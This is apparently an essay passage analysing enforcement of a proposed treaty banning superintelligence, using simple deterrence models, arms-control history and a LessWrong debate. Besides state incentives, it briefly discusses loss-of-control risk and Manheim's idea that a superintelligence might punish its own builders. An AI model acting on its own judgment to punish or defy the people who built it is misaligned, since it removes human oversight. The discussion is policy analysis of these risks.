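With p at 0.8 and q at 0.5, China has a 40 per cent chance of being stopped, and the loss must exceed 1.5 times the gain to deter a violation. If q rises to 0.9, the loss need only exceed about 0.39 times the gain. Detection does little to deter violations if governments rarely act on it. If inspectors caught every violation but governments acted on only one in ten, the loss would have to exceed nine times the gain.

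This version treats honesty as safe, but other governments might falsely accuse an honest state. Let a be the chance of a false accusation, and suppose that governments act on it as often as on a true one. An honest state then expects to lose aqL, and cheating doesn't pay only when

(1 − pq)G < (p − a)qL.

| Chance of timely detection (p) | Chance that others then stop the project (q) | Loss needed with no false accusations | Loss needed if honest states face a 20 per cent chance of one |
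|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.5G | 2G |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.1G | 1.4G |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.39G | 0.52G |
| 1 | 0.1 | 9G | 11G |

Deterrence depends on the gap between p and a. If accusations were unrelated to guilt, no penalty would deter anyone, because honest states would suffer as often as cheats. A looser standard of evidence can therefore weaken deterrence even though it catches more violators. With q at 0.5, if a looser standard raised detection (p) from 80 to 90 per cent but false accusations (a) from 20 to 50 per cent, the loss needed to deter a violation would rise from 2G to 2.75G. This is a reason to worry about the low bar of "credible evidence" in the MIRI draft.

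The model doesn't account for leaders acting on their own guesses about these numbers, which may be badly wrong. It also contains no rival, although leaders may cheat because they think a rival already has. It treats p and q as unrelated, although a government that hides a project well may also have buried it too deep to bomb. And it omits the losses and the risk of war that an attacker would face, which largely determine q.

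### Do treaties need penalties?

Some scholars of international law would dispute the model's starting point, because they think most governments intend to keep the treaties they sign. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) attribute most breaches to unclear wording, a lack of money or administrative capacity, or social and economic changes that a government could not control. They recommend clearer rules, technical help and better ways to settle disputes. They distrust sanctions, partly because retaliation can provoke more retaliation and do more damage than a minor breach.

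A three-week delay in declaring a permitted training run fits this account well. A hidden cluster doesn't, because nobody builds one through administrative confusion.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that states comply with most treaties because most treaties ask for little. They compare judging treaties by compliance to judging school orchestras by counting mistakes. An orchestra that has cut most of its rehearsals can still make few mistakes by choosing easier music. They think a treaty's need for enforcement depends on its depth, or how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

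In one worked example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent, and each punishes cheating by raising its tariffs again for a time. The threat of only two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent. Even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the treaty's benefits.

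The MIRI draft would be a very deep treaty, since it bans training that companies already do and want to expand. Downs and colleagues concede that there are exceptions to the rule that deep treaties need enforcement. The INF Treaty and the first START treaty made real cuts without enforcement provisions, although the Soviet system that had built the weapons was collapsing at the time.

Their work also shows a conflict between deterrence and the law of countermeasures. A penalty deters only if the violator would lose at least as much as it hoped to gain. But the size of a lawful countermeasure depends mainly on the injury, and a hidden run might injure nobody until it finished. A lawful countermeasure could then be far too small to deter, so an AI treaty would need to set larger penalties of its own.

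A penalty must also be worth carrying out. The economist Scott Barrett has stressed in his work on environmental treaties that a threat is credible only if the countries that made it would rather carry it out than back down once somebody cheats. Suppose a forbidden project needs years of imported chips. An embargo would stop it and inflict a loss equal to the violator's hoped-for gain, and suppliers are 90 per cent likely to impose one. With p at 0.8, that deters the project. If the threat were instead an air strike that would inflict twice the loss but had only a 40 per cent chance of happening, the violator could expect to gain from cheating, even though the threatened penalty is harsher.

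There are reasons to think q would be low. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The long dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar supports this, though the American withdrawal from the INF Treaty does not. Other countries may be reluctant because a violation doesn't threaten them. Roberts noted that Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states little in Iraq's. An AI that could kill everyone would threaten every country, but this would affect what governments did only if they believed it.

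Downs and colleagues suspect that the most effective enforcement may be decentralised, without perfectly coordinated action by every party. This gives some support to self-help, although their examples are mostly trade restrictions and other economic pressure.

### When inspections make a state less safe

A state could in principle remove all doubt by letting inspectors go anywhere, but few do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why, using a formal model in which one state may arm in secret while another monitors it and may attack or arm in response. In the model, if inspections revealed only whether the first state was arming, the two could always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat.

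Inspectors looking for violations also learn where a country is weak. Monitoring has to be thorough enough to catch cheating, but not so revealing that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq feared the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction prevented inspectors from reassuring the world that the programmes were over, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The great powers had more success limiting large warships, which spies could count without permission.

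A treaty right to attack could make this problem worse, because the party holding it could also use inspectors' reports to choose targets. If China kept inspectors out for that reason, a clause meant to raise L would lower p.

Monitoring AI data centres could also expose secrets unrelated to compliance. A War on the Rocks article notes that one cluster may serve companies, intelligence agencies and the military, and that a monitor could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computers and where the bottlenecks are. The article proposes monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from other information and lets the inspected state check what inspectors collected. It acknowledges that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government.

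### Would an informed government cheat?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) takes the more hopeful view that a government that understood superintelligence would not want to build it first. Americans who want to race assume that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. The paper accepts that assumption but argues against racing. A system that powerful would give rivals a reason to attack before it was finished. It could destroy the country that built it if people lost control, and even if they kept control, the few people running it might escape any democratic check.

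Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma, in which racing makes sense only for a state that expects its rival to race. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. On these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Imperfect inspections would be enough to provide that confidence, and they expect little need for enforcement beyond a shared fear of war.

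The argument depends heavily on how much a leader values racing alone. At a value of 9, he would hold back only if he were more than 50 per cent confident that his rival would too. At 12, he would race whatever his rival did.

Some leaders may well see advanced AI as a prize. A War on the Rocks article argues that a country that expects its lead to become a lasting monopoly would have no incentive to accept monitoring. A leader who put the chance of disaster at 1 per cent would still go ahead unless he thought disaster would be more than 99 times as bad as success would be good. The treaty would also have to deter leaders who took office after their country signed it.

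Enforcement could be useful even if every government understood the risk. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it races to build one. Inspections and penalties that cut the chance of China building one below 10 per cent would reverse that decision. They would deter China and reassure an American government that preferred to comply.

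In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (13 October 2026), David Manheim, who writes about AI risk, proposes making superintelligence a less attractive prize through a public agreement that anyone who cheats to build it should suffer more than they gain. He expects the punishment to come from the superintelligence rather than from other states. The system would probably learn about the agreement from its training data. If it shared human ideas about treachery, it might refuse to reward the people who had cheated to build it, or might punish them. Building a system that did not share those ideas would be even more foolish.

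Unlike ordinary penalties, the one in Manheim's agreement would reduce G even for a violator that nobody caught. But it would take effect only after the event the treaty is meant to prevent. A government might also expect the system it built to obey it. Manheim accepts that this is possible, though he calls it self-defeating, and claims only that his agreement would shift incentives at least marginally.

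For penalties that states impose, the simple model gives a more exact rule than Manheim's. The violator's loss has to exceed its gain only when its chance of being stopped is below 50 per cent.

### The LessWrong dispute over treaty law

A similar disagreement began in April 2026 on LessWrong, an internet forum popular with people who worry about superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, started it with *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026), in which he argued that private violence against AI companies would be useless as well as wrong, because other companies would carry on. He thought only a worldwide ban could work, and that governments would have to be willing to use force to uphold it. That force, he wrote, should be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", like the force behind tax law, which people can escape by paying their taxes.

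Yudkowsky wants governments to state the threat bluntly, because wars can start when one side misreads the other. He cites the view that Hitler mistook polite British warnings over Poland in 1939 for weakness. But Hitler had seen Britain and France let him remilitarize the Rhineland in 1936, so blunter language might not have convinced him.

Critics on the forum replied that powerful states ignore treaties when their interests diverge. In 1994 Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory, and it later invaded. The critics also thought that a ban would mainly restrain law-abiding countries. They noted that the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons after joining the treaty that banned them. They added that many leaders might expect to win an AI race, whereas both superpowers expected to lose a nuclear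 war.

Defenders of a treaty answered that North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon 21 years after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so even weak enforcement may have delayed the test. They added that governments did not see the invasion of Ukraine as a threat to human survival, and might take much greater risks to prevent something they did see as one.

The Ukrainian case is weaker evidence against an enforcement clause than it seems, because Ukraine's 1994 agreement had no such clause. The signatories promised to consult each other, and to go to the Security Council if Ukraine faced nuclear aggression, but they did not promise to fight. The North Korean delay is also hard to interpret, because the 1994 fuel-oil deal covered eight years of it.

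Both sides of the dispute accept that governments act on what they believe about the danger. If American and Chinese leaders feared superintelligence more than war, their threats against each other would be credible, but neither would much want to cheat. If they feared it less, a treaty clause probably would not make them fight. An enforcement clause would matter most when powerful governments that feared superintelligence faced a weaker one that still thought it could gain from building it.

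### How the right could cause a war

A clause can reduce violations and still increase the number of attacks. Suppose twenty states could each hide a forbidden project. Accusers catch 80 per cent of cheats and wrongly accuse 20 per cent of honest states. Without the clause, four states cheat, and other governments attack in response to one accusation in ten. With the clause, one state cheats, but governments attack in response to half of all accusations. The expected number of attacks rises from about 0.6 to 2.3, and 1.9 of these hit honest states.

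If the clause deterred every state and only 2 per cent of honest states were falsely accused, the expected number of conflicts would fall from about 0.35 to 0.2. These numbers are invented. In this example, the clause makes conflict less likely only if it deters almost every state and false accusations are rare.

Some false accusations would be deliberate. AI data centres are commercially valuable, so a government could use a supposed violation as a pretext for destroying those of its companies' competitors. Article XII bans seizing territory or resources, but it does not clearly ban destroying data centres for commercial advantage.

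Outsiders would struggle to tell a pretext from a mistake. In August 1998, after bombings at two American embassies in Africa, the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that it linked to chemical weapons. Roberts cites this as one of several cases where American evidence failed to persuade critics, and says many allies came to see the United States as chronically unreliable on such matters. He adds that other governments sometimes find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to act on it.

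Suspicion could also lead a government to attack early. Katzke and Futerman think the attacker might convince itself that a limited strike would lead only to a limited war. They cite a war game in which countries that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. A suspected state that expected an attack would have reason to finish and copy its model quickly, or to disable the attacker's forces first. The same danger exists without a treaty under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

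The right would also protect strong states better than weak ones. Every party would have it under Article XII, but few could use it against a great power. If other states had only a 5 per cent chance of stopping an American project after detecting it, and p were 0.8, the loss would have to be 24 times the gain to deter the United States. Chayes and Chayes similarly doubt the legitimacy of sanctions because only major powers can impose them alone. Small countries might refuse to join a treaty that exposed them to attack and gave them no realistic way to respond when a great power cheated.

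Yudkowsky considers a case in which North Korea, which he says has about fifty nuclear bombs, builds an unmonitored data centre from stolen chips. He thinks other governments should threaten to destroy the site with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, because that would end badly for it.

He may be right if North Korean leaders believed the attack would stop at one building. They would have much less to lose by using nuclear weapons if they thought an invasion had begun. His example also assumes that the United States and China are both frightened and want the site closed. In the test case, China is the violator, and it has a far larger arsenal than North Korea's.

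### Which safeguards would help?

Joint authorisation is the strongest safeguard against pretext and error, and it need not weaken deterrence. Suppose each of three governments, judging separately, would approve action against 80 per cent of real violations and 20 per cent of false ones. If all three had to agree, they would act on only about 51 per cent of real violations, but on less than 1 per cent of false ones. If two out of three were enough, they would act on about 90 per cent of real violations and 10 per cent of false ones, so they would do better on both than a single government acting alone.

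This advantage shrinks if all three rely on the same informant or if allies vote out of loyalty. A vote would give small states a say in decisions, but they would still depend on stronger states to carry them out.

Compensation would undo some of the damage that false accusations do to deterrence. In the simple model, fully compensating honest states attacked by mistake would lower the loss needed for deterrence from 2G to 1.5G. It would also make attacking on a pretext more expensive. But money can't bring back people killed in the attack, and a government may refuse to pay. The owner of the Sudanese factory sued the United States, and in 2010 an American appeals court dismissed the case because it considered the attack a political question. A treaty could require the attacker to deposit money with a neutral institution before it acts.

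An attack may destroy the evidence needed to review it later, because the best record of what a data centre was computing is usually on its own machines. A treaty could require the attacker to give its evidence to a neutral body before attacking, so that it could not change its justification afterwards. Review might then discourage unjustified attacks by a government that expected to need the other parties' cooperation again. Review would not help much if the target had already retaliated.

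Prior notice would give an innocent government a chance to admit inspectors and a guilty one a chance to back down, but it would also give a violator time to copy the model or prepare its defences. A reasonable compromise is to give notice of the demand but not of the time or method of attack. In the test case, China might get 24 hours to switch off the machines and admit inspectors. A run that takes 29 days on a thousand chips would advance by only about 3 per cent in that time, but China could still copy the model.

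A promise of limited aims matters most against a nuclear-armed violator, because a government that expects to survive an attack has less reason to escalate. The promise lowers L but may raise q by making an attack less dangerous for the attacker. The target may also doubt the promise. Libya agreed to give up its weapons programmes in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government. North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons.

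The method of attack can make a promise of restraint more or less credible. If the attacker cuts power to one building, the target can see that the damage is limited. But a bomber heading for a data centre looks much the same on radar as one heading for a missile silo, and Chinese commanders might have only minutes to decide which it was.
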